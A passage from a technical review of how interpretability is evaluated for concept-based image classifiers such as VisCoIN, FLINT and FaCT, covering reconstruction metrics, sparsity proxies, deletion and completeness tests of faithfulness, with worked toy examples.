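|---|---|---|
| MSE | 0.113 | 0.161 |
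| LPIPS | 0.712 | 0.545 |
| FID | 53.16 | 15.85 |

FLINT is better on pixel error, and VisCoIN is better on the other two metrics. To see how this can happen, suppose part of a wing has fine stripes, with pixel values that alternate between 1 and −1. A decoder that paints the whole area a flat grey, with the value 0, is off by 1 at every pixel, so its MSE is 1. A decoder that draws perfect stripes one pixel too far to the left is off by 2 at every pixel, so its MSE is 4. The grey patch has the lower pixel error, but only the misplaced stripes show that the bird has striped wings.

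Parekh and colleagues prioritize perceptual similarity for this sort of reason, and they are probably right to do so for a system that explains concepts through generated images. But their case for LPIPS depends on how people will use the images, and the table can't show that people learn more from them.

FID has a different weakness because it compares sets of images rather than individual pairs. Shuffling the reconstructions so that each photograph was paired with the wrong bird would not change the score. A decoder can therefore score well by producing realistic birds that look little like the ones in the photographs. When Parekh and colleagues varied the number of concepts in VisCoIN, LPIPS and FID ranked the four models in opposite orders.

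| Number of concepts | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.624 | 6.3 |
| 128 | 0.578 | 8.64 |
| 256 | 0.545 | 15.85 |
| 512 | 0.537 | 17.27 |

With few concepts, the generator perhaps receives little information about the particular bird and produces a typical one, which looks realistic. An evaluator would have recommended 64 concepts if they had reported only FID, but 512 if they had reported only LPIPS.

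VisCoIN's reconstruction scores also depend on more than its concepts. The version in the comparison has a second set of activations that supplies five of the generator's 14 input vectors. This set is used only to improve the image, and the prediction head never receives it. Without it, LPIPS on the bird data rises from 0.545 to 0.584 and MSE from 0.161 to 0.187. VisCoIN would still beat FLINT on LPIPS, but 0.584 is the fairer figure for how much of the image its 256 concepts capture.

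### Sparsity as a proxy

Parekh and colleagues measure sparsity by counting, for each class, the concepts whose average relevance to that class exceeds a threshold t, and then averaging over the C classes:

S(t) = (1/C) · Σ_c Σ_k 1[r(k, c) > t]

FLINT does better than VisCoIN at every reported threshold, with fewer relevant concepts. At a threshold of 0.5, FLINT has 3.4 relevant concepts per bird species and VisCoIN has 6.1. At 0.7, the figures are 1.5 and 2.3. The size of FLINT's advantage depends on the threshold, since VisCoIN has about 1.5 times as many relevant concepts at 0.7 but 2.7 times as many at 0.2.

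The formula counts only positive relevance. In the toy bird classifier, the long beak had a relevance of −0.25 for species A, so the formula leaves it out. It would do so even at −1, where the beak would count against the species as strongly as any concept counted for it. The explanation for a class that the model recognises partly by the absence of certain concepts can therefore seem shorter than it is.

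Short explanations take less time to read, but Parekh and colleagues argue against shortening them further. They were more concerned with reconstruction, which they regard as the main weakness of earlier systems, and thought six relevant concepts out of 256 was reasonable. They also warn that too much compression can make concepts less interpretable and more like class scores. In the extreme case, the classifier that used the 200 species scores as its concepts would have one relevant concept per species at any threshold below 1, fewer than either FLINT or VisCoIN. But its explanation for classifying a bird as a bronzed cowbird would be only that the bird is a bronzed cowbird. FLINT's 1.5 concepts at the highest threshold don't prove that it has this problem, and its training includes a term meant to prevent it. Still, a lower count could mean that an explanation is less informative rather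 than clearer.

Nauta and Seifert (2023) give another example in *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers*. A classifier that has to decide whether a picture contains a sun or a dog could use a single prototype that responds to both. This would be as compact as possible, but two prototypes would be easier to understand.

FLINT does better on pixel error and sparsity, and VisCoIN does better on LPIPS and FID. Which system is more interpretable depends on what the explanation is for. A user who wants to see what a concept looks like has reason to prefer VisCoIN, while one who wants a short list of concepts has reason to prefer FLINT. An evaluator should decide on the purpose before seeing the results, because with this many proxy metrics most systems can come out ahead on at least one.

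### How researchers evaluate explanations in practice

Nauta and colleagues searched twelve major computer science conferences from 2014 to 2020 and found 606 papers whose titles mentioned explanation or interpretation. They included 361, of which 312 introduced a new explanation method. One in three of those 312 offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that looked convincing, and one in five included a study with users. They drew twelve properties of a good explanation, called the Co-12 properties, from the literature. Nauta and Seifert later worked out how to test each one in part-prototype networks.

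| Property | Meaning | Test in a part-prototype network |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | The explanation is faithful to the model | Holds by design, except for the image patches that illustrate prototypes |
| Completeness | It covers the model's behaviour | Covers the output by design; ask whether users can predict that output |
| Consistency | Identical inputs get identical explanations | Retrain from another random start and compare |
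| Continuity | Similar inputs get similar explanations | Compress or slightly alter the images |
| Contrastivity | It tells one outcome from another | Holds by design; check that different prototypes respond in different places |
| Covariate complexity | People can understand its features | Check that a prototype's closest patches show the same thing |
| Compactness | It is short | Count prototypes and look for duplicates |
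| Composition | Its format is clear | Compare formats with the same content |
| Confidence | It includes a measure of certainty | Test whether the stated confidence is reliable |
| Context | It meets the user's needs | Run studies with users |
| Coherence | It agrees with prior knowledge | Compare prototypes with annotated parts |
| Controllability | The user can influence it | Let users change or remove prototypes |

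Parekh and colleagues use "consistency" in an unusual sense, to mean that changing a concept has the same effect in different images. The closest property in the Co-12 scheme is covariate complexity.

The entries marked "by design" cover the reasoning from prototypes to class, but not whether a prototype responds to what a person sees in its patch. Nauta and Seifert therefore recommend testing the patches, for instance on synthetic images where the researcher knows which features matter. They also cite a finding that more than 200 of ProtoPNet's prototypes are identical or visually similar, so the number of prototypes overstates the number of different features the model detects.

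Some researchers have used the scheme outside image classification. For example, *EXCODER* (2026), a paper on classifying time series, uses Co-12 properties to choose its tests.

Dembinsky and colleagues reviewed metrics for evaluating explanations. They considered 1,459 papers, read 866 in full, and kept 362 that proposed a new metric or a variant of one. They sorted the metrics by similarity into 41 groups. The metrics in 18 of these groups directly measure fidelity, their term for faithfulness, so researchers agree that it matters but have no standard way to measure it. Few of the metrics have a threshold for a good score, and they recommend comparing results with a naive or random baseline instead.

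Dembinsky and colleagues found published metrics for concept explanations in only six of the 41 groups, compared with 25 for feature attributions, which score individual inputs such as pixels. They judge that another 16 groups could be adapted to concepts, but nobody has validated those adaptations. The review did not test whether metrics in the same group agree when applied to the same model. It therefore gives evaluators little evidence about which metrics to trust for a concept-based classifier.

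### What happens when a proxy becomes a training objective

Researchers who have a formula for interpretability can train models to score well on it. Nauta and colleagues see this as the most promising direction for the field, because a model could then learn to be both accurate and interpretable. Dembinsky and colleagues are more cautious and cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

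Part of the problem arises even when researchers only choose among finished models. Write a model's score as m = q + e, where q is its true interpretability and e is the error in the proxy, both measured from the average model. If q and e are independent and normally distributed, with variances σ_q² and σ_e², the expected true quality of a model with score m is

E[q | m] = m · σ_q² / (σ_q² + σ_e²)

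When the variance in models' true quality equals the variance in the proxy's error, a model that scores 10 points above average on the proxy is on average only 5 points better than average. The winner of a large comparison is likely to be a good model, but its proxy score is also likely to overstate its quality.

Training can do more damage than selection because it can increase e. A penalty on the number of concepts falls when a model removes redundant ones, but it falls just as much when the model merges "sun" and "dog". The optimiser may make either change because the objective doesn't measure which one a person would want. VisCoIN shows a milder version of this problem, in which a stronger loss term for getting the original classifier to recognise reconstructed images improved the faithfulness score but made the images less like the photographs.

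Testing on new images shows whether a model has memorised its training images, but it doesn't solve this problem. A model that merges "sun" and "dog" will also merge them on new images, and its sparsity score will be just as good. Ordinary accuracy is less vulnerable because the correct species label is close to what the user wants.

Training objectives also affect the comparison between VisCoIN and FLINT. FLINT's decoder was trained only on pixel error, while VisCoIN's objective also includes LPIPS. FLINT's entropy terms push it towards short explanations, which score well on the sparsity count. Each system's wins on these measures therefore partly reflect what it was trained to optimize. They are evidence that the training worked, but weaker evidence that one set of concepts is easier to understand. A fairer test of the images would use a perceptual measure that neither system had trained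 on, built on a different network from the one in VisCoIN's objective.

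## Faithfulness measured by removing concepts

An explanation is faithful if it identifies what the model used to make its prediction. The usual check is to remove the concepts listed as important in the explanation and see whether the prediction changes. If a classifier predicted species A because of the red eye, removing the "red eye" activation should lower its confidence in species A. If its confidence stays the same, either the red eye didn't matter or another concept made up for its loss.

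Removing a concept usually means setting its activation to zero. The toy bird classifier assigned species A a probability of 0.85, with relevances of 1 for the red eye, 0.1 for the yellow head and −0.25 for the long beak. The table shows the effect of removing each concept alone, and of removing both concepts with positive relevance at once.

| Removed | Score for A | Score for B | Probability of A |
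|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.7 | 0 | 0.85 |
| Red eye | −0.3 | 1.0 | 0.21 |
| Yellow head | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.88 |
| Long beak | 2.2 | −0.5 | 0.94 |
| Red eye and yellow head | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.27 |

Removing the red eye lowers the probability of A from 0.85 to 0.21, which is consistent with the explanation. Removing the yellow head as well raises it to 0.27, even though the explanation lists the yellow head as evidence for A. The probability rises because the yellow head supports B more strongly than A, which relevance doesn't account for. Removing every concept with positive relevance therefore produces a smaller fall than removing only the red eye.

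One remedy is to measure A's score instead of its probability. The score falls at each step, from 1.7 to −0.3 to −0.5. Another remedy is to calculate each contribution from the difference between the weights for A and B. The red eye then contributes 3.0 to the choice of A over B, the yellow head −0.3 and the long beak −1.0, so the test would not remove the yellow head.

### From a correlation to a deletion curve

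In 2018, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tested their self-explaining networks by removing one concept at a time. They set the concept's weight to zero, recorded how far the probability of the predicted class fell, and correlated these falls with the relevance scores. In the toy classifier, the falls are 0.63 for the red eye, −0.04 for the yellow head and −0.09 for the long beak, and their correlation with relevance is 0.98. This is nearly perfect, even though removing the yellow head has the opposite effect from the one its relevance suggests. When one concept dominates, the correlation depends mostly on whether that concept's relevance matches the effect of removing it.

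Removing concepts one at a time also misses redundancy. If two concepts both respond to a red eye, the model may do almost as well without one of them, so each will look unimportant. Later tests therefore remove several concepts. *Towards Spatially-Aware and Optimally Faithful Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar, Dalal and Ahuja, 2025) calls one version of this test concept deletion. The evaluator removes concepts from most to least important, records the score or probability after each removal, and reports the area under the resulting curve. An explanation counts as more faithful when this area is smaller, because the prediction collapsed sooner.

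For the toy classifier, removing the red eye, then the yellow head, then the long beak changes the probability of A from 0.85 to 0.21, then 0.27, and finally 0.50, when no evidence is left. The area under this curve, measured as its average height, is 0.39. Removing the concepts in the reverse order gives 0.85, so the area clearly separates a good ranking from a bad one. A related measure counts how many concepts must be removed before the model gives a wrong answer, which here is one.

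Researchers also differ in where they remove the concept. Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, compare the tests that came with several methods for finding concepts in an already trained network. ACE paints the concept's pixels grey, while MCD fills them in with plausible image content. One of CDISCO's two tests zeroes the model weights associated with the concept. CRAFT zeroes the concept's activation and rebuilds the layer's features from the remaining concepts. Some of these tests record accuracy and others record a class score, so numbers from different papers can't be compared.

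Zeroing an activation just before a linear head tests almost nothing, because the class score is a sum of contributions and removing a concept lowers it by exactly that concept's contribution. Every model with a linear head would pass, including one whose concepts are random sums of features. Kumar and Ahuja go further and argue that merging the explanation with the model makes faithfulness checks unnecessary. This is true of the sum in VisCoIN's head, but the generated images that explain VisCoIN's concepts play no part in the original prediction, so they could be wrong about what the classifier uses.

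### VisCoIN's removal test

Parekh and colleagues remove concepts before the decoder rather than before the head. For an image x with predicted class ĉ, their test has five steps:

1. Calculate the concept activations and the relevance of each concept to ĉ.
2. Regenerate the image from the unchanged activations, classify the result, x̃, and record the probability of ĉ.
3. Set every activation with a relevance above a threshold τ to zero.
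4. Regenerate the image from the edited activations, classify the result, x_rem, and record the probability of ĉ again.
5. Subtract the second probability from the first.

The score for one image is

FF(x) = g(x̃)_ĉ − g(x_rem)_ĉ

where g(·)_ĉ is the probability that the classifier gives to ĉ. The comparison starts from the regenerated image rather than the photograph, so detail that the decoder always loses doesn't count as an effect of the removal. Parekh and colleagues adapted the test from earlier work on audio classifiers and report the median over 1,000 random test images. A lower threshold removes more concepts. For comparison, they also removed the same number of concepts at random.

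| Data set | τ | Random removal | FLINT | FLAEM | VisCoIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200 | 0.1 | 0.034 | 0.004 | < 0.001 | 0.251 |
| | 0.2 | 0.007 | 0.002 | < 0.001 | 0.146 |
| | 0.4 | 0.001 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | 0.044 |
| Stanford Cars | 0.1 | 0.035 | 0.001 | < 0.001 | 0.161 |
| | 0.2 | 0.016 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | 0.118 |
| | 0.4 | 0.002 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | 0.034 |
| CelebA-HQ | 0.1 | 0.030 | 0.254 | 0.091 | 0.267 |
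| | 0.2 | 0.018 | 0.201 | 0.151 | 0.171 |
| | 0.4 | 0.005 | 0.070 | 0.107 | 0.074 |

On the bird data at τ = 0.1, removing VisCoIN's relevant concepts lowers the probability of the predicted species by a median of 0.251, compared with 0.034 for random removal and 0.004 for FLINT. The results on cars are similar. On faces, VisCoIN leads at the lowest threshold, FLINT at the middle one and FLAEM at the highest.

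FLAEM's scores on faces also show that removing more concepts can have less effect. Its score is 0.151 at τ = 0.2 but only 0.091 at τ = 0.1, which removes the same concepts and possibly more. Perhaps some of the extra concepts supported the other class more strongly, as the yellow head does in the toy classifier.

VisCoIN clearly beats random removal, but that baseline is weak. Many of the 256 concepts are barely active in any one image, and setting a tiny activation to zero changes almost nothing. Keeping only the 128 most active concepts lowered the bird classifier's accuracy by less than half a point, so about half of a random selection would be concepts that barely affect its accuracy. A stricter baseline would choose at random among the active concepts, or remove the same total activation.

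The baseline also uses VisCoIN's number of concepts. FLINT has fewer relevant concepts per class and a different decoder, so it would need its own random baseline. Parekh and colleagues note that FLINT and FLAEM do no better than random removal on birds and cars, but the comparison can't show that either system ranks its own concepts no better than chance.

### How much of the score depends on the decoder

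A probability can't fall below zero, so the score for an image can't exceed the probability of ĉ before the removal. This limit matters a great deal for FLINT. In an appendix, Parekh and colleagues report that FLINT classifies 4.5% of its regenerated bird images correctly, compared with 58% for VisCoIN. On the original photographs, FLINT's accuracy was 77.2% and VisCoIN's was 79.44%.

For at least 72.7% of the test images, then, FLINT classifies the photograph correctly and the regenerated image incorrectly. In these cases, the species predicted from the photograph starts the test with a probability of at most one half, and probably much less in most of them. If FLINT spread its probability evenly over the 200 species, each would get 0.005, and even a perfect explanation could not score higher than that. FLINT's score would therefore be close to zero whichever concepts its explanations named,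 so 0.004 is poor evidence that they are unfaithful.

Dividing the drop in probability by its starting value would partly correct for this. In the toy classifier, removing the red eye lowers A's probability by 75% of its starting value. An evaluator could also restrict the test to images that keep their predicted class after regeneration. Parekh and colleagues report neither result, so the size of FLINT's real disadvantage is unknown.

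Their other faithfulness test has the same problem. It starts with every concept at zero, adds back the most active 2, 4, 8 and so on up to all 256, and plots the accuracy on the regenerated images. The area under this curve is 0.407 for VisCoIN and 0.042 for FLINT, but FLINT's curve can only rise to 4.5%. Dividing each area by the system's final accuracy gives 0.70 for VisCoIN and 0.93 for FLINT, which reverses the ranking. That doesn't make FLINT more faithful, because little can be learned about its concepts at an accuracy of 4.5%. The test also adds concepts by activation instead of relevance, so it doesn't check whether the explanation's relevance ranking is correct.

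VisCoIN does better on regenerated images partly because one term in its training objective, the reconstruction-classification loss, penalises it when the original black-box classifier responds differently to the regenerated image and the photograph. Parekh and colleagues trained the bird model with four different weights for this term and measured faithfulness at τ = 0.2. Lower LPIPS values are better.

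| Weight of the loss | Faithfulness | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.520 |
| 0.1 (chosen) | 0.146 | 0.545 |
| 0.2 | 0.236 | 0.607 |
| 0.5 | 0.240 | 0.634 |

Without the loss, VisCoIN's score drops from 0.146 to 0.001, below FLINT's 0.002. This is the more equal comparison, because FLINT trains its decoder only on pixel error. The images resemble the photographs slightly more closely without the loss, so poor image quality can't explain the drop. A more likely reason is that the classifier depends on small details that the generator leaves out unless training forces it to include them. The ablation can't confirm this, because the loss also trains the concept extractor, and the concepts may differ between the four models.

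Parekh and colleagues included the loss so that the regenerated images would contain the features that matter for classification. This is sensible for a system that explains its predictions through images, because a decoder that never draws red eyes can't show a user what a "red eye" concept does. Parekh and colleagues also suggest that a large weight may lead the generator to add spurious features that the classifier detects, which keeps the prediction the same even though the image is far from the original. They chose a weight of 0.1 because they cared more about images that people could recognise than about a higher faithfulness score.

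Faithfulness also depends on the generator. On faces, Parekh and colleagues replaced StyleGAN2-ADA with an older generator, ProgressiveGAN. VisCoIN's accuracy barely changed, from 87.71% to 87.82%, but its faithfulness at τ = 0.2 more than doubled, from 0.171 to 0.37. They suggest this is partly because ProgressiveGAN may change the image more strongly when an activation changes. They still preferred StyleGAN2-ADA because its reconstructions were perceptually closer to the originals.

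Another difference between the two versions is that the StyleGAN decoder also receives VisCoIN's second set of activations, the supporting representation. The removal test does not change these activations, so x_rem still contains information about the original photograph that never passed through a concept.

This could bias the score in either direction. If the supporting representation carries clues to the species, those clues remain after the removal and make the fall in probability smaller. But they also make the first regenerated image easier to recognise, so the probability starts higher and can fall further.

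Parekh and colleagues added the supporting representation because 256 concepts hold much less information than the generator's input, and reconstructions from the concepts alone were disappointing. Using 512 concepts without the supporting representation gave worse reconstructions (LPIPS 0.568) than using 256 concepts with it (0.545). They assigned the generator's three coarsest and two finest input vectors to the supporting representation because they expected the vectors in between to carry most of the features that distinguish classes. That is plausible for a feature like a red eye but less so for a bird's overall shape. Their ablation of the supporting representation reports only image quality, so its effect on faithfulness is unknown. Running the removal test on the version without it would be a simple way to measure that effect.

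The 0.251 result does show that VisCoIN's generated images change with the concepts its head relies on, and that the classifier responds to the change. Parekh and colleagues had criticised earlier systems for leaving visualisation out of their evaluations, and their own test includes it. But because the test measures the concepts, the decoder and the classifier's reaction to artificial images together, it can't show that VisCoIN's concepts are more faithful than FLINT's.

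### FaCT's deletion curves

FaCT has no image decoder, so Parchami-Araghi and colleagues remove its concepts inside the network. The layers above the concept layer then compute the class scores from the remaining concepts. FaCT's concept contributions add up exactly to each class score, but the test is still informative because the weights in that sum depend on the activations, so removing one concept changes the weights on the others.

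A concept's contribution is exact for the intact image but only approximates the effect of removing the concept, as a single B-cos unit shows. In a common form, the unit's output is the weighted sum of its inputs multiplied by the absolute cosine of the angle between the inputs and the weights. Suppose the weights are 0.6 and 0.8 and two concepts supply inputs of 3 and 4. The inputs and weights point in the same direction, so the cosine is 1 and the output is 5, of which the first concept contributes 1.8 and the second 3.2. Without the second concept, the weighted sum is 1.8, the cosine is 0.6 and the output is 1.08. Removing the second concept therefore lowers the output by 3.92, more than its contribution of 3.2. The approximation can get worse as more layers lie between the concept and the class score.

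Parchami-Araghi and colleagues ran the test on 50 random ImageNet classes with eight images each. They deleted concepts in order of importance and recorded both the top class score and the overall accuracy. They kept the model and its concepts fixed and compared three ways of ranking the concepts:

- **FaCT's contributions** come from the model's own sum.
- **Saliency** uses the gradient, which is how fast the class score changes with each activation.
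- **Sobol indices** come from switching many random combinations of concepts on and off and estimating how much of the variation in the score each concept causes.

Deleting concepts in the order of FaCT's contributions produced the steepest falls, and its lead was largest in the early layers. This comparison avoids the main problem with VisCoIN's, since every ranking starts from the same prediction and so has the same room to fall. The Sobol ranking was at a disadvantage, though, because it used few samples. CRAFT, which uses a few concepts per class, bases its Sobol estimates on 32 sets of samples. With 8,192 or more concepts, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues had enough compute for only four sets, which still required more than 32,000 passes through the network per image. The result shows that FaCT's contributions take little compute and rank concepts better than a four-set Sobol estimate,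 but a Sobol estimate with more sets might outperform them.

Accuracy fell suspiciously fast at the second of four blocks in a DenseNet-121, where deleting just a few concepts made it collapse. A small set of concepts was active in every image and contributed to every decision. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues think these concepts store the layer's average features. An ordinary autoencoder can store an average in its bias terms, but FaCT's autoencoder has none, because bias terms would prevent the contributions from adding up exactly.

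A concept that is active in every image is a poor explanation for any particular one. It may be essential to the network without helping to determine which class the network predicts. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues initially present the sharp drop as a sign of faithful contributions. In one sense it is, because the contributions did identify the concepts whose loss does the most damage, but a steep curve doesn't show that the remaining concepts are in the right order.

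They therefore repeated the test at the early layers of the DenseNet and a ResNet-50, but kept the always-active concepts in place. The sharp drop disappeared, but FaCT's contributions still beat both alternatives. This second result is the stronger evidence because it concerns the concepts that differ between images.

### Does zero mean absent?

All of these tests assume that an activation of zero means the concept is absent. Suppose that in the toy classifier, birds without red eyes have an average "red eye" activation of 1.2, perhaps because the concept also responds a little to dark eyes. Replacing the activation of 2.0 with 1.2 instead of 0 gives A a score of 0.9 and B a score of 0.4, so the probability of A falls only to 0.62. The fall is 0.22 with this baseline and 0.63 with zero, even though the model, photograph and explanation are the same.

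Deleting a concept without affecting others is even harder when concepts overlap. Suppose a layer represents "red eye" by the direction (1, 0) and "yellow head" by (0.6, 0.8), and an image contains one unit of each, giving the features (1.6, 0.8). If an evaluator rebuilds the features without the red eye, the result is (0.6, 0.8), which removes too little of the red eye because it still extends 0.6 units in that direction. If the evaluator instead removes everything in the red-eye direction, the result is (0, 0.8), which also loses part of the yellow head because it extends only 0.64 units in the yellow-head direction, compared with 1 for a complete yellow head.

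Kumar and colleagues compared such methods on a ResNet-50 further trained on Caltech-101, a collection of images of everyday objects. They used each of three standard techniques to find 12 concepts for the "face" class, then deleted the concepts one at a time from a single face image. The area under the curve varied considerably between deletion methods, even with the same concepts in the same order. With principal component analysis, which describes each image by its deviations from an average, deleting all 12 concepts left the average face, so the features still contained plenty of evidence for a face.

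One image can show that the choice of method can matter, but not how much it usually matters. Using the same biased baseline for every system may preserve their ranking, but Kumar and colleagues give two reasons why that isn't enough. They want a faithfulness measure to be able to judge an explanation without comparing it to others. They also point out that designers can tune their concepts to a particular deletion method, in which case the ranking would reflect the tuning. VisCoIN's reconstruction-classification loss has a similar effect, whatever its purpose, because it raises the score under one particular removal test.

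The objection is weaker for sparse concepts. At any position in an image, at most 64 of the thousands of concepts in a FaCT layer are active, so zero is the normal value for nearly all of them and a reasonable way to represent absence. The exceptions are the always-active concepts, which are never zero in a real image. This is another reason to trust the test that did not remove them. Zero is also a natural choice for VisCoIN, but a less certain one because its sparsity penalty doesn't force most concepts to be exactly zero.

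A more principled method, called marginalisation, replaces the activation with values it takes in other images and averages the resulting predictions. This doesn't require any single value to mean "absent". But the replacement values should be plausible given the rest of the image, and Kumar and Ahuja warn that averaging over many concepts at once takes a lot of computation. Even if 27 concepts could each take only two values, there would be 134 million combinations. Random sampling would reduce the computation but make the result less precise.

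### Activations that no photograph produces

Even if zero is a normal value for every concept, zeroing several together may create a combination that never occurs in a real image. Suppose an evaluator removes the concepts for a cowbird's eye, beak and head colour but leaves those for its feathers and feet. No training photograph had those activations, so the network was not trained to handle them. If the prediction changes, the cause may be the missing evidence or the unusual combination.

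Kumar and Ahuja take this concern from research on pixel-based explanations, where attacks based on it have succeeded. In one, researchers modified a model so that it relied on an undesirable feature for realistic inputs but behaved differently on the unrealistic inputs that explanation methods generate. The explanations then failed to reveal the feature. A dishonest designer might try something similar with concepts.

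Kumar and colleagues tested how often deleting concepts produces unfamiliar activations. They deleted ten concepts one by one at an intermediate layer of a ResNet-50 and used an automatic detector to flag features unlike those of intact test images. For concepts from clustering, the share of flagged images rose substantially as they deleted more concepts. For concepts from non-negative matrix factorisation, which describes features as sums of non-negative parts, the main increase began only after the seventh deletion. For principal component analysis, the detector flagged nothing, because every edited image kept the average features.

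Removing all the concepts from clustering left only zeros, which the detector classified as normal, although it's hard to imagine a photograph that would produce them. So a low rate of flagged images doesn't prove that a deletion is safe. Still, the results for non-negative matrix factorisation suggest a practical compromise of relying on the first few deletions and giving little weight to the rest of the curve.

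The severity of the problem depends on the computation between the deleted concept and the prediction. Kumar and colleagues accept that it matters less at the layer just before a linear head, because a weighted sum works the same way on unfamiliar inputs as on familiar ones. But deletion at that layer is also least informative for a model like VisCoIN, since the result follows from the weights. Tests in earlier layers can reveal more, but the nonlinear layers above may react unpredictably to the deletion.

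FaCT's early-layer curves are exposed to this risk. The collapse after deleting the always-active concepts may be an example, because the network had never processed an image without these average features. Comparing rankings under the same deletion method controls for only some of the general damage, since a ranking could score well by putting first the concepts whose removal produces activations least like those the network has processed before.

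VisCoIN's test involves even more nonlinear steps, since the generator has to draw a new image and the classifier has to process it from the beginning. But the generator learnt to produce realistic birds, and VisCoIN's training keeps the generator's inputs close to their average, so removing a few concepts may yield a more ordinary bird instead of an impossible one. Parekh and colleagues measured the realism of images with unchanged and with amplified concepts, but not of images with concepts removed. Comparing the FID score of those images with that of ordinary reconstructions would show whether the classifier was responding to a less distinctive bird or to an unrealistic image.

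Kumar and Ahuja conclude that deletion tests are too unreliable to use even as a point of comparison. That is a strong conclusion to draw from curves for one face and a detector that accepts a blank set of features. It would also rule out FaCT's comparison, which uses the same model, concepts and deletion method for every ranking. The objections apply more strongly to comparisons like the one between VisCoIN and FLINT, where the concepts, decoder and starting probability differ. Kumar and Ahuja prefer to leave the activations unchanged and measure how well a simple function can rebuild the model's output from the explanation.

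## Faithfulness measured by rebuilding the prediction from the concepts

An evaluator can also check, without changing the activations, whether the explanation is enough to recover the model's score. In the toy bird classifier, the three concepts contributed 2.0, 0.2 and −0.5 to the score for species A. These add up to 1.7, exactly the score the classifier gave A, so nothing outside the explanation went into that score.

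The sum is exact because the toy classifier's head is a single linear layer. For other models, researchers have to decide what the explanation should recover (every class score, the predicted class or the true label) and how much computation to allow between the explanation and the result. The same explanation can look nearly perfect under one choice and very poor under another.

### How FaCT turns a deep network into a sum

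A layer in an ordinary network multiplies its input by fixed weights, adds constants called biases, and sets negative results to zero. When several such layers lie between a concept and the class score, nobody can read the concept's contribution from the weights. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues avoid this problem in FaCT by using B-cos layers and removing the biases from the sparse autoencoder.

For any given image, the B-cos layers above the concepts act as a single matrix, because each unit's cosine factor scales its weights.

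The autoencoder fits the same pattern. Setting negative values to zero is the same as multiplying positive values by 1 and negative values by 0. The decoding step multiplies each concept's dictionary vector by that concept's activation and adds up the results.

Suppose the dictionary vectors are (1, 0) for "red eye" and (0.6, 0.8) for "yellow head", with activations of 2 and 1. The rebuilt features are

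2 · (1, 0) + 1 · (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8)

If the layers above amount to weights of 0.5 and 1 for this image, the class score is 0.5 × 2.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.1. The red eye contributes 2 × 0.5 = 1.0, and the yellow head contributes 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.1. A bias of 0.4 in the last layer would raise the score to 2.5, and the extra 0.4 would come from neither concept.

In general, let u(p, k) be the activation of concept k at position p in the image, and w̃(p, k) its effective weight for class c. Then

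score for c = Σ_k Σ_p w̃(p, k) · u(p, k)

and the inner sum is concept k's contribution. The layers below the concepts are also B-cos layers without biases, so each activation is likewise a sum of contributions from pixels. The same arithmetic links concepts in different layers. In one published example, an early "yellow" concept supplies 4.3% of the score for "school bus", and a "curve" concept supplies 2.9% of the activation of a later "wheel" concept.

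Parchami-Araghi and colleagues used these sums to study a basketball photograph that the model had classified as volleyball. Concepts they describe as a ball, jerseys, a person in a shirt, and limbs contributed to both scores, which helps explain why both were high. Other concepts contributed to only one score. Subtracting each concept's contribution to basketball from its contribution to volleyball would show why volleyball scored higher. Because both sums are exact, these differences would add up exactly to the difference between the two scores.

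### What an exact sum leaves open

FaCT's sum explains the network that runs on the rebuilt features. The original B-cos network used slightly different features, so a sum over the same concepts would miss whatever the autoencoder lost. Kumar and Ahuja point out that there is no clear relationship between errors in the features and errors in the prediction, so the average size of that loss is a poor guide to how much it matters. For example, if the features are (10, 1) and a class has weights of 0 and 5, rebuilding the features as (7, 1) gives a squared error of 9 but leaves the score unchanged. Rebuilding them as (10, 0) gives a squared error of 1 but reduces the score from 5 to 0.

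Different sets of contributions can also add up exactly to the same score. Suppose a score is the product of two concept activations, 2 and 3. One can treat the second activation as a weight on the first and credit the first concept with all 6 points. One can equally credit the second concept with all 6, or each concept with 3. All three explanations add up to 6, yet setting either activation to zero would remove the whole score.

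Other networks can also divide a score into contributions that add up to it exactly, as B-cos layers do. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues note that any piecewise-linear function can take the same form, which covers many ordinary networks if one accounts for their biases. Every one of these divisions would pass a test of addition, so the evidence that FaCT divides the score sensibly comes from its deletion curves.

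An exact sum does not make the concepts understandable, since a linear head over random sums of features also produces exact contributions. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues acknowledge that some of FaCT's concepts are uninterpretable, and they leave open whether a model without such concepts could perform as well.

### Recovering the prediction with a learnt mapping

Many concept explanations don't provide a sum to check. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, a 2022 work on explaining trained networks, describes the usual alternative, which is to test whether the model's output can be recovered from the concept activations. If it can't, the model is probably using information that the concepts miss.

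Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, turned this idea into a completeness score. They train a small network to convert concept activations back into the features of an intermediate layer, then pass those features through the rest of the original model. The score compares the resulting accuracy with the model's own:

completeness = (accuracy from concepts − chance) / (accuracy of model − chance)

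For a bird classifier with 200 species and an accuracy of 80.56%, chance accuracy is about 0.5%. If the concepts alone gave 70% accuracy, their completeness would be (70 − 0.5) / (80.56 − 0.5), or about 0.87.

A set of important concepts can still be badly incomplete. Yeh and colleagues describe a model that checks whether an odd number of its yes-or-no concepts are present, where each concept is equally likely to be present or absent. Completeness is 1 when all the concepts are known but drops to 0 when one is missing, because the missing concept can always reverse the answer.

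This score uses accuracy measured against the true labels, so a mapping that corrected some of the model's mistakes would raise the score, even though it would describe the model less faithfully.

The mapping can also perform computation that the user never sees. Yeh and colleagues used a network with 500 hidden units as the mapping, far more than anyone could calculate mentally. They say that if completeness is high but the concepts make no sense to people, the model may rely on other concepts that are hard to explain. Or the mapping may have recovered features from meaningless concepts, as a linear head can do with random ones.

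### "Faithfulness" and "fidelity" in FLAEM

Sarkar and colleagues use "faithfulness" for the accuracy of FLAEM's concept classifier on the true labels. They use "fidelity" for how often that classifier agrees with the backbone, which makes the actual prediction. The table gives both percentages for the bird data and for AwA2, a set of photographs of 50 kinds of animal described by 85 attributes.

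| Data set | Trained on concept labels? | Backbone accuracy | "Faithfulness" | "Fidelity" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
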